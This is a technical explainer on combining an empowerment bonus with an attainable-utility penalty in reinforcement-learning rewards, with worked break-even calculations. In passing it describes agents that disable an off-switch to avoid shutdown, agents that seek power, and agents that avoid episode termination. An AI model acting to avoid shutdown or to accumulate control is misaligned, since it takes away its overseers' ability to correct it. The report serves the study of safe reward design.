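# Combining an empowerment bonus and an attainable-utility penalty in one reward: scales, horizons and estimation error

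## What are an empowerment bonus and an attainable-utility penalty?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers often add further terms to the reward for the task, and the empowerment bonus and the attainable-utility penalty are two of these. An empowerment bonus rewards the agent for being in situations where its own actions can bring about many different futures. An attainable-utility penalty lowers the reward for actions that change how well the agent could pursue goals other than the one it has. The bonus came out of attempts to give agents a drive that needs no particular task, and the penalty came out of research on AI safety. A designer can have good reason to want both, but they may conflict, because a single action, such as picking up a key, can open many futures and also change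 how well the agent could pursue other goals.

### Reward, value and Q-value

At each time step the agent is in a state, which describes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, for which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard notation.

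The discount factor, gamma (γ), is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward received k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, and the sum of these discounted rewards is the return. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), so this fraction is a rough count of how many steps ahead matter. For γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, and for γ = 0.996 it is 250.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. A Q-value is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. The attainable utility of a reward function in a state is the state's value for that reward function under the best possible policy. Every Q-value below assumes the best possible behaviour after the first action. Agents seldom know these values and have to estimate them. In Q-learning, the most common method,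 the agent moves its estimate after each step part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its highest Q-value estimate for the next state.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces empowerment with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without comparing all the lives they might lead with and without it. Options seem to have value before anyone knows what they are for. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as a count of the options "available and visible to the organism", measured using information theory.

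Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome, usually in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives about 3.32 bits for ten equally likely outcomes. Mutual information is the uncertainty about one thing that disappears on learning another. For an action A and the next state S′ it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′) is the entropy of the next state and H(S′ | A) the entropy that remains once the action is known. Suppose that every action sets off the same coin toss. The next state then has 1 bit of entropy, but the action carries no information about it, and the mutual information is zero. Variety in the outcomes counts only as far as the agent controls it.

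Mutual information still depends on how often the agent takes each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the maximum over all ways of distributing the choices. In the theory of communication it is the highest rate at which a noisy line can reliably carry a message. Here the actions are the message and the later state is what arrives at the other end. For *n* steps, a sequence of *n* actions takes the place of the single action, which gives *n*-step empowerment:

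Eₙ(s) = the maximum, over all distributions of action sequences, of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; state after n steps), starting from s.

The distribution that attains the maximum is used only in the calculation. Salge and his co-authors stress that the agent works out how it could affect the world and need not act that way. The calculation gives each state a number, much like a value function, as Mohamed and Rezende (2015) point out in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this number potential empowerment, to distinguish it from effective empowerment, the amount that a given set of learned skills achieves. Effective empowerment never exceeds potential empowerment.

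In a deterministic world the formula becomes very simple. Each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) is left to maximize. Entropy is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and so

Eₙ(s) = log₂(number of states the agent can reach in n steps).

The count is the number of reachable states, not the number of action sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a maze where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but in an open part of the maze these lead to only 13 different squares, so two-step empowerment there is 3.70 bits rather than 4.64 (calculated for this report). Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of reachable states always adds 1 bit, whether from two to four or from 1,000 to 2,000. Some authors use natural logarithms and measure empowerment in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats),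 which rescales every bonus by the same factor.

Randomness lowers empowerment, as the coin toss suggests. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimated empowerment across a maze with random teleporters and found that it collapsed at the teleporter entrances, where the agent has no control over its destination.

Empowerment also does not measure how large an effect is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with a button that cuts the power to a million houses. Pressing the button or leaving it alone leads to two different outcomes, which gives one bit of empowerment, the same as a switch on a desk lamp.

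### Attainable utility preservation

The penalty starts from values. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which it has no instruction to pursue, and the agent learns Q-values for each of them alongside those for its task. Whenever it considers an action, it compares these auxiliary Q-values with the ones it would have after doing nothing:

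P(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |.

Here Qᵢ is the Q-value for the *i*-th auxiliary reward function, and the no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step. If the agent breaks a vase, its prospects fall under every reward function that has to do with vases, and the sum registers the fall. The bars mean that a rise in prospects costs as much as a fall of the same size. (The published version also divides the sum by a scaling term.)

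The choice of auxiliary functions mattered surprisingly little in the experiments of Turner and colleagues. They drew the functions at random, thirty to a trial by default, and found that five were enough for the agent to avoid the side effects in their small gridworlds. Their explanation is that an agent that can still pursue a handful of arbitrary goals can probably still pursue the one its designers meant to give it. Gridworlds are a weak test of that claim, but *SafeLife*, a suite of large and chaotic environments based on Conway's Game of Life, is a harder one. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random auxiliary function let the agent finish its task in *SafeLife* and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead.

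Any penalty on change needs a baseline, a state to measure the change from. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that the obvious baselines give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a motive to prevent any change, whoever causes it. In the paper's sushi restaurant example, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would now be had the agent never acted, the agent loses that motive but gains one to undo its own work. For example, suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to its destruction. The unbroken vase then differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for this at every step, so it puts the vase back after collecting the reward.

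The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from its current state. Earlier changes become part of the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty only once for each change and never for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues tested the alternatives in five gridworlds, and the results fit the argument. With the never-acted baseline, the agent returned the vase to the belt. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. The stepwise version with longer look-ahead passed all five tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for the same reasons, though it penalizes only harmful changes.

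A single-step comparison can underestimate how much an action changes what the agent can attain. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing now is worth γ/(1 − γ), nearly as much, because the Q-value assumes the best behaviour from the next step on, which is to disable the switch then. The difference is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor used in these experiments. The paper's remedy is to have the agent do nothing for several steps in both branches before comparing them, which requires a model of the environment. The formula above and the penalty in the example below use the simple one-step version.

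### One reward with both terms

With task reward r, bonus weight beta (β) and penalty weight lambda (λ), the combined reward is

R(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E(s) − λ · P(s, a),

where E(s) is the empowerment of the state the agent is in. Each half of the formula is ordinary practice. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives task reward plus β times an internal reward as the common form, and adds that designers usually fix β by hand although its value can strongly affect learning. Krakovna and colleagues write task reward minus a weighted penalty. Since β turns bits into units of reward and λ does the same for differences in Q-values, neither number means much alone. Wherever the task reward is zero, only the ratio λ/β affects what the agent does.

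The case for the bonus is strongest when the task reward is sparse. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal has no reward to learn from before then, and an internal reward can provide one. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) reported little earlier work on combining empowerment with a task reward, and supplied a joint objective and a proof that learning on it converges. More recently, Garg and colleagues added an empowerment term to an agent that had to reach goals with sparse rewards in simulated mazes, a ball game and a block-moving task. Learning improved on five of their nine combinations of task and data and stayed about level on the other four. Their term was a little different from β · E(s). It predicted the highest empowerment anywhere along the agent's path, and its weight faded to zero over the first half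 of training. The result therefore supports using empowerment to guide exploration, but is weaker evidence about a permanent bonus.

A designer wants the penalty because task rewards leave things out. A reward for moving a box across a room doesn't account for a vase in the way, and Amodei and colleagues note that nobody can list every such object in advance. They also raised a concern about power. They would prefer a cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never intends to use the water there. To discourage such positions, they considered subtracting empowerment from the reward, though it is usually added. But they saw that an agent could then lower its empowerment by smashing the vase, since it would lose the option to smash it later. AUP addresses the same concern in a different way. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*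 (Turner, 2022) presents AUP alongside proofs that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and alongside POWER, a measure that averages attainable utility over many reward functions.

So a designer who adds both terms hopes the agent will explore well while leaving the world and its own ability to affect it mostly unchanged.

### The key example

Keys are a common example in writing on empowerment. Amodei and colleagues contrast an agent locked in a small room with one that has the key. In Ji and colleagues' gridworld, the agent that maximizes its empowerment over time first fetches a key, which opens areas it could not otherwise enter, and then settles in the middle of the larger area it can now reach. The example here simplifies these scenarios so that every quantity can be calculated by hand.

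The agent starts in a state L (for low). From L it can enter either of two rooms, and once in a room it stays there forever. It can also take a key, which moves it to a state H (for high). From H it can enter any of sixteen rooms, including the two it could enter from L. In both L and H it can also wait, which is the no-op. All transitions are deterministic.

| State | Rooms the agent can be in one step later | One-step empowerment |
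|---|---|---|
| L, without the key | 2 | 1 bit |
| H | 16 | 4 bits |
| Any room | 1 | 0 bits |

These figures count only rooms as outcomes. If waiting also counted, they would be 1.58 bits at L and 4.09 bits at H. This would complicate the arithmetic without changing anything of substance.

Each auxiliary reward function gives every room a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which the agent would collect for each step it spends there. L and H themselves give no reward. In one version of the example, the key is available only once, so the agent loses its chance if it waits. In the other, the key stays available as long as the agent remains in L.

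For example, an auxiliary function might give rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 in the two rooms open from L and 0.9 in the best of the other fourteen, with γ = 0.9. An agent that takes the key spends one step in L and one in H, then receives 0.9 at every later step, so the Q-value of taking the key is 0.9² × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29. If the offer lapses when the agent waits, the best room it can still reach gives 0.6, and the Q-value of waiting is 4.86. This function adds the difference, 2.43, to the penalty for taking the key. Losses relative to waiting are also penalized. Walking straight into the room that gives 0.3 has a Q-value of 2.70, which is 2.16 lower than waiting, so the function adds 2.16 to the penalty for that action.

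If the key instead stays where it is, waiting delays the agent by only one step, since it can take the key next time. The Q-value of waiting rises to 6.56, so taking the key adds only 0.73 to the penalty. This is less than a third of the earlier figure, although taking the key still leads to the same sixteen rooms and 4 bits of empowerment.

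## Do the bonus and the penalty measure the same thing and cancel?

Taking the key in the example raises the agent's empowerment from 1 bit to 4, which increases the bonus. It also increases the penalty, because fourteen of the sixteen rooms are new, so the agent could get more reward under, on average, seven in eight of the auxiliary reward functions. Empowerment and attainable utility overlap, and several theorems connect them, but they don't always rise together in a fixed proportion. If they did, some choice of weights would make the bonus and penalty cancel, leaving only the task reward. The proportion depends on how many options the agent already has, and some actions change one quantity without changing the other.

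### What they have in common

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging attainable utility over many reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)].

Here V_R(s) is the attainable utility of R in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a room with no exit has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two such rooms has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. So POWER also counts options, weighting them by how much they help.

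The AUP penalty is a closely related measure. Turner proves that the penalty, averaged over auxiliary functions, is at least as large as the change in average attainable utility. An agent is therefore always penalized for gaining or losing power relative to doing nothing. In the key example the two quantities are equal, because the agent with the key can still enter both of the original rooms, so its attainable utility does not decrease for any auxiliary function.

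On the empowerment side, the best evidence of overlap is Theorem 4.3 of Ji and colleagues. An agent has a set of skills, learns what the reward function is, and picks the skill that suits it best. Let J be the average reward it gets this way, and let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of skill and the future state. Then

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8.

The denominator is about 2, so each nat of effective empowerment guarantees about half a unit of reward, and each bit about a third. If the skills reach the maximum, the same guarantee holds for potential empowerment.

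The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that can choose among its existing skills but cannot learn new ones. The future state is the one the agent occupies at a random time, and the discount factor determines how late that time tends to be. Each state's reward is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution over states. If b is uniform, the variance equals the number of states. Because the variance scales this way, splitting a state into two identical halves does not change the distribution of returns.

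The proof first compares the best skill with any particular skill and with one picked at random. Whatever the rewards are, the best skill does at least as well as either. Rewards average zero, so the expected value of the better of those two is half the expected gap between them. That gap depends on how far the future states under the particular skill differ from the average over all skills. The proof then shows that the mutual information can be large only if these differences are large.

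In experiments reported in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also found that the estimated effective empowerment of agents built on language models correlated strongly with their average performance across goals. They tested the agents in text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and in web-browsing and tool-use tasks. When they made the Tower of Hanoi harder by using five disks instead of three, empowerment fell as a share of its theoretical maximum, and average reward fell too. But effective empowerment depends on the agent's competence as well as its surroundings, whereas the Q-values in the AUP penalty assume optimal behaviour. A closer counterpart to effective empowerment would be Turner and colleagues' second version of POWER, which counts only the policies the agent knows about.

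Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that maximizing empowerment leads directly to power-seeking. In other accounts, including the POWER paper, agents seek power because it helps them get reward. Hayashi and Takahashi imagine an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which gives it more control. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers that region, while one that cares only about reward might be indifferent.

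The paper's formal argument concerns AIXI, an idealized agent that plans optimally over all computable environments, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. It reinterprets a term in Self-AIXI's objective, the distance between the agent's policy and the optimal one, as part of variational empowerment, an approximation to empowerment. As the agent learns, this distance shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. But the paper's equation defines variational empowerment as true empowerment minus this distance, so the rise shows that the approximation approaches the true value, not that the agent reaches states where it has more control. The paper reports no experiments and assumes unlimited computing power. For the combined reward, the conclusion hardly depends on AIXI, because an agent that receives a bonus for each extra option has a reason to acquire options,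 and AUP penalizes it for doing so.

### What another option is worth

We can compare the two scales directly in the key example. Suppose a state gives access to k permanent rooms, and each room's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of the k rooms gives less than x with probability xᵏ, so its average reward is k/(k + 1). The state's POWER is this average, and its empowerment is log₂ k. Neither figure depends on the discount factor, so differences in horizon don't affect the comparison.

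Suppose also that the agent receives the bonus for a gain only once, although β · E(s) adds it again at every step the agent stays in the state. The break-even ratio is then the gain in bits divided by the gain in POWER. The figures below are this report's own calculations.

| Number of rooms | Gain in empowerment | Gain in POWER | Break-even λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1 bit | 0.133 | 7.5 |
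| 4 to 8 | 1 bit | 0.089 | 11.3 |
| 8 to 16 | 1 bit | 0.052 | 19.1 |

In general, the break-even ratio for going from k rooms to 2k is 2k + 3 + 1/k. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of rooms, reaching about 2,000 for an agent that already has 1,000. Empowerment has no upper limit, whereas Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the average reward of the best state in the environment, which is less than 1 here. Measuring the penalty in raw Q-values instead of POWER would multiply every gain by the same factor (8.1 in the key example, with γ = 0.9 and an offer that lapses). The break-even ratios would all be smaller, but they would still grow roughly in proportion to the number of rooms.

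No fixed pair of weights can therefore cancel all three gains. Suppose λ is ten times β. Going from two rooms to four adds β to the bonus and 1.33β to the penalty, so the agent declines. Going from eight to sixteen also adds β to the bonus but only 0.52β to the penalty, so the agent accepts. A designer who worries about power would presumably want the reverse, with the penalty holding back the agent that already has many options. The key, which takes the agent from two rooms to sixteen, adds 3β to the bonus and 2.75β to the penalty, so the agent takes it, although it would turn down a key to just two extra rooms.

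How far the ratio drifts depends on the distribution of rewards. For standard Gaussian rewards, the three break-even ratios are 2.1, 2.5 and 2.9. For exponential rewards, where large values are rare but have no upper limit, they are 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5, and they settle near 1.44 as the number of rooms grows (worked here). With fixed weights, the bonus and penalty would then nearly cancel each time the number of rooms doubled. Uniform rewards behave differently because they have a ceiling, and the best of a handful of rooms is already close to it. Turner and colleagues drew auxiliary rewards from the uniform distribution in their AUP experiments.

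Power over goals can also be defined so that the mismatch disappears. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) both propose measures of a human's power, for use by an AI system meant to protect it. In both, a person who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has a power of log₂ k, as with empowerment. One of the later paper's axioms explains the logarithm by requiring that a person's power add up across situations that do not interact. Someone with two attainable goals in one situation and eight in another has sixteen combinations of goals, so their power is 4 bits, the sum of 1 bit and 3 bits. POWER does not add up in this way. But a penalty on changes in a logarithmic measure would cancel the bonus for every gain in the table at λ = β, so switching to such a measure would create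 the problem that AUP's different scale avoids.

The terms can cancel only when the agent gains options. When it loses them, the bonus falls and the penalty rises, so both lower the reward. At a ratio of 10.9, the penalty for going from two rooms to sixteen offsets the bonus of 3β. If the agent then goes from sixteen rooms back to two, when doing nothing would have kept all sixteen, the lost bonus lowers its reward by 3β and the penalty lowers it by another 3β. Krakovna and colleagues point out that maximizing empowerment would by itself discourage irreversible side effects, though it would also give the agent a motive to interfere with events around it.

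### When more bits go with less reward

In the rooms example, states with more empowerment always have more POWER. Ji and colleagues show that this can fail, since their theorem gives a lower bound and does not rank states. Their counterexample compares two starting states. From the first, the agent has two skills, each of which leads with certainty to its own permanent state. From the second, it has three skills, each of which reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60. Empowerment is 1 bit in the first state and 0.57 bits in the second, yet under the theorem's reward distribution the agent can expect 0.80 from the first and 0.95 from the second (figures calculated for this report).

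Part of this reversal comes from the variance of the rewards, which is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second because the number of target states differs. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1 in both cases, the averages are 0.667 for the pair and 0.6625 for the three, and the ranking no longer flips. A little more reliability brings the reversal back. If each of the three skills reaches its own target 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, the averages are 0.667 and 0.675, while the three still have only 0.66 bits of empowerment. An agent that moves from the pair to the three then has better prospects on average, but it loses bonus and incurs a penalty, so both terms count against the move instead of cancelling.

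The bound also gets looser as the number of options grows. For an agent that can reach any of k permanent states with certainty, the average reward is 2.3 times the guaranteed minimum when k is 2 and 5.1 times when k is 16 (calculated for this report, with rewards scaled as in the theorem). The paper's experiments show the same trend. A large bonus is therefore a poor guide to the size of the penalty.

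The theorem depends heavily on its first assumption, that the number of states is finite. Ji and colleagues construct continuous environments in which empowerment is unlimited but the choice of skill barely affects reward. They place the targets of K skills inside a tiny ball of radius ε. The skills remain perfectly distinguishable, and empowerment is γ log K, which grows without limit as K increases. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2ε.

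For example, the ability to stop at any of 1,024 positions within the same millimetre gives a robot arm close to 10 bits of empowerment. If the auxiliary reward functions are smooth and change by at most 1 per metre, the choice of position changes each reward by at most 0.001, so there is almost no penalty to offset the bonus. If the designer gave each position its own independent random reward, the positions would count as 1,024 rooms, and the penalty would return. The choice of auxiliary functions mattered little in small gridworlds, but here it determines whether the penalty is negligible.

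Ji and colleagues also relax the assumption that the reward distribution treats all states alike. When rewards vary more in some respects than in others, the guarantee weakens as the smallest of these variations shrinks, and it can fall to zero. For any number of skills, they construct a distribution under which empowerment is still γ log K but being able to choose a skill has no value. For example, the reward might be the same in every room, with only its size uncertain. The agent with sixteen rooms would then have 4 bits of empowerment but no reason to prefer any of them. If a designer chose auxiliary functions of this kind, the agent would incur no penalty for gaining access to the extra rooms, so the penalty would not offset the bonus.

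### Exchanging one set of options for another

AUP can also penalize a change that leaves the number of options the same, because a rise in attainable utility under one auxiliary function does not offset a fall under another. Turner proves that, averaged over a continuous distribution of reward functions, the penalty is zero only if the action and the no-op lead to the same distribution over states. An action can therefore be penalized even if it leads to a state with the same POWER as the no-op would, although the penalty stays small for moves that the agent can undo in one step.

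Such exchanges don't change empowerment. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing reductions in empowerment, but saw that this would miss some side effects. In their sushi conveyor belt example, if the agent destroys a vase by putting it on the belt in place of the sushi, it might be able to reach as many states as before, so its empowerment would not change.

If an action permanently swaps the agent's two rooms for two others, the agent's empowerment stays at 1 bit and its POWER stays at 2/3. Under a given auxiliary function, however, the best new room is usually better or worse than the best old one, by an average of 4/15, or 0.267 (worked here). The penalty for the swap is therefore nearly the same as the 0.275 penalty for going from two rooms to sixteen, but the bonus is zero for the swap and 3 bits for the increase to sixteen.

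This mostly helps the designer, because a side effect that replaces some options with others earns no bonus and the penalty applies in full. If every change in attainable utility came with a matching change in empowerment, the bonus could cancel the penalty for any side effect.

### Penalizing empowerment itself

The bonus and the penalty would cancel exactly if the penalty were on empowerment itself. Amodei and colleagues considered such a penalty in 2016, in which empowerment is subtracted from the reward. Combining it with the bonus would give (β − λ) · E(s), so the designer would choose only a single coefficient, whose sign would determine whether the combined term rewarded or penalized empowerment.

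Amodei and colleagues also described the converse of the power switch that counts for only one bit, a case in which empowerment is high and the effect is small. If someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, the agent's actions determine what is on the paper, so its empowerment is as high as it can be even if nothing else changes. AUP does not automatically avoid this problem. Auxiliary rewards that depend on the complete state of the world, including the paper, also make control over the notes valuable, so the designer has to choose auxiliary functions that leave the notes out.

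Turner and colleagues rejected the proposal when they introduced AUP, because empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". They do not elaborate, and the objection is only partly right. Adding a second button that does the same as the first doesn't change empowerment, because channel capacity depends on distinct outcomes. But if the designer lets a single action stand for the ten small movements that take the agent to the door, one-step empowerment covers a much larger area. And if a dial with 1,024 settings replaces an on/off switch, empowerment rises from 1 bit to 10, even if the settings hardly differ in their effects. If each setting has its own random reward, POWER rises too, but only from 0.667 to 0.999 (calculated for this report). Attainable utility therefore also depends on how the designer describes the world, but its upper bound limits the effect.

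The most detailed comparison of the two measures is in an appendix to the POWER paper. Turner and colleagues object that *n*-step empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of *n*, unrelated to the agent's discount factor. In their example, a state's empowerment alternates between two values for odd and even *n*, so it never converges as *n* grows, whereas POWER converges as γ approaches 1. The version of empowerment that Ji and colleagues use largely meets this objection, because it is based on the state at a random future time, and the discount factor determines how far ahead that time tends to be.

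Another example in the appendix, about the agent's path, is a journey with two possible first stops and two possible destinations. In one world the first stop determines the destination, and in the other the traveller can reach either destination from either stop. Empowerment is 1 bit in both worlds, whether it counts first stops or destinations. POWER is higher in the second world because a traveller who wants a particular stop and a particular destination can always have both there, but not always in the first.

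Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could account for this by measuring the agent's control over whole trajectories. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment this way for a human working alongside a robot, and lets the human respond to events along the way. The resulting value is at least as high as when only end states are counted. It is 1 bit and 2 bits for the two journeys, so empowerment and POWER now rank the two worlds in the same order.

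## What if the bonus is paid for a state and the penalty for a change?

The break-even ratios so far counted the bonus for new options only once. But an agent with many options receives a large bonus at every step, while with the stepwise baseline it incurs the AUP penalty only once, when it gains the options. The further ahead the agent looks, the larger the total bonus is relative to the penalty.

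### The key at a long horizon

Take the version of the example in which waiting forfeits the key, and set γ = 0.996, the default in the experiments of Turner and colleagues. Both terms use this discount factor for now. Suppose that no task reward is within reach, and that the agent either waits in L forever or takes the key and waits in H forever. It collects β per step in L and 4β per step in H. Either way it spends the first step in L, so the difference begins one step later:

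3β × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 3β × γ/(1 − γ) = 747β (worked here).

Waiting is never penalized, so the only penalty is the one for taking the key.

Agents trained on empowerment alone settle down like this. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to maximize the discounted sum of empowerment over all steps. A simulated four-legged robot walked to the middle of its arena and stayed there, and a robot gripper moved in close behind some blocks and stayed there. Partway through the episode, a second policy takes over and uses these positions to carry out skills, such as knocking the blocks in different directions. An agent with the combined reward has only one policy, and the agent loses bonus whenever it uses up its options.

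### The scale term

The published AUP penalty divides the sum of changes by a scale term,

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op),

which is the agent's total attainable utility, over all the auxiliary functions, if it does nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues included it because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. Doubling them all would double the raw penalty without changing anything that matters. (They also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead.) After the division, the penalty is the total change as a fraction of what the agent could already attain.

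For the key this fraction is easy to find. Whether the agent takes the key or waits, it can be in a room two steps later, so both average Q-values contain the factor γ²/(1 − γ). The best of sixteen rooms gives 16/17 on average and the best of two gives 2/3. With many auxiliary functions, the common factor cancels and the penalty is

λ × (16/17 − 2/3) / (2/3) = 0.41λ.

The horizon has dropped out of the penalty but not out of the bonus. The break-even ratio is 747/0.41, or about 1,800.

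| Form of the penalty | Penalty for taking the key, γ = 0.996 | Break-even λ/β, γ = 0.9 | Break-even λ/β, γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the scale term | 0.41λ | 66 | 1,814 |
| Raw Q-value changes, averaged | 68λ | 12 | 11 |
| Raw Q-value changes, summed over 30 functions | 2,042λ | 0.40 | 0.37 |

All figures were calculated for this report. Raw Q-values and the stream of bonuses both grow like 1/(1 − γ), so without the scale term the ratio hardly depends on the horizon. It is also almost the same as the 10.9 obtained by counting the bonus once and measuring the penalty in POWER, because that calculation omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from both terms and this one includes it in both.

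The penalty is used both with and without a scale term. The experiments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* dropped the term and averaged the raw changes. By default, they raised λ gradually to 0.1 during training. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with larger values it stopped moving. A value of λ that works with one form of the penalty is therefore little help in choosing a value for the other.

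The scale term also limits the penalty for gaining options. For an agent that already has k rooms, the penalty for gaining access to others never exceeds λ/k, however many there are (calculated here for uniform rewards). From L, the penalty would be 0.41λ for a key to sixteen rooms and just under 0.5λ for a key to a million, while the extra bonus would rise from 3 bits per step to almost 19.

### Why lambda must stay below 1

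A designer could accept a break-even ratio of 1,800 and simply make λ very large. But the scale term rules this out for any task that ends when the agent reaches its goal. In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent earns a reward of 1 for entering a goal square, and the episode then ends. After that it can earn nothing under any auxiliary function, so every auxiliary Q-value for entering the goal is zero. The sum of changes equals the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, which is the scale term itself. The fraction is exactly 1, and the reward for reaching the goal is

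1 − λ.

Without any bonus, an agent with λ above 1 gets a negative return for finishing the task and zero for standing still, so it never finishes. Turner and colleagues observed this in every environment they tested and with every set of auxiliary functions they drew. With their default of λ = 0.67, the agent keeps about a third of the reward for finishing.

The designer chooses a single λ, which has to work both where the agent finds a key and where it stands next to a goal. λ must be more than about 1,800 times β to deter the agent from taking the key, and less than 1 to let it finish the task. It can meet both conditions only if β is below about 1/1,800. With a more ordinary-looking β of 0.01 and the default λ, the agent recovers the whole penalty for taking the key after ten steps in H.

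The limit looks extreme partly because the agent receives β for each bit at every step. At β = 1/1,800, three extra bits over the whole horizon add up to 0.41, a large part of the goal reward. A designer who tries a few round numbers for β is still likely to start far too high.

Removing the scale term doesn't help, even though it lowers the break-even ratio to 11. The penalty for ending the episode from a state with the same prospects as L would then be 165λ, so λ would have to be below 1/165 for the agent to finish. Combined with the ratio of 11, this gives the same limit on β as before (calculated here). The penalty for taking the key is 0.41 times the penalty for ending the episode with or without the scale term, which only changes the units.

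The bonus lowers the limit on β further, because an agent that ends the episode also stops receiving bonuses. An agent next to the goal with 1 bit of empowerment could collect another 249β by waiting forever. It finishes only if 1 − λ is larger than 249β, which lowers the limit on β to about 1/2,060. With 4 bits to give up, the limit is about 1/2,810 (calculated for this report). The same incentive appeared when Ji and colleagues ran their method in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Death leaves an agent with no control over anything, and the trained agents learned to dodge and kill enemies although their reward had no term for survival. This incentive is useful in a survival game but a nuisance when the designer wants the agent to finish and stop.

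Finding a suitable λ by trial and error may also be hard. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reply that this is not enough in general, since lowering λ by a fixed step can take the agent straight from inactive to unsafe. For example, under the combined reward with β = 1/2,200, the agent leaves the key alone only if λ is above 0.82, and it finishes the task from a state with 1 bit only if λ is below 0.89. If a designer lowers λ from 1 in steps of 0.1, the agent does not finish the task at 0.9 and takes the key at 0.8 (worked here).

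### Paying for changes in empowerment

If the trouble comes from paying for a state, one repair is to pay for a change instead. For a move from s to s′, the bonus becomes

β · [γE(s′) − E(s)].

This is an example of potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding rewards to guide learning, and a potential is any function that assigns each state a number, here its empowerment. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a discounted difference of potentials leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other bonus on transitions is guaranteed to do so unless the designer knows more about the environment.

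The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over a whole path, the discounted bonuses, leaving out β, are

[γE(s₁) − E(s₀)] + γ[γE(s₂) − E(s₁)] + γ²[γE(s₃) − E(s₂)] + … = −E(s₀).

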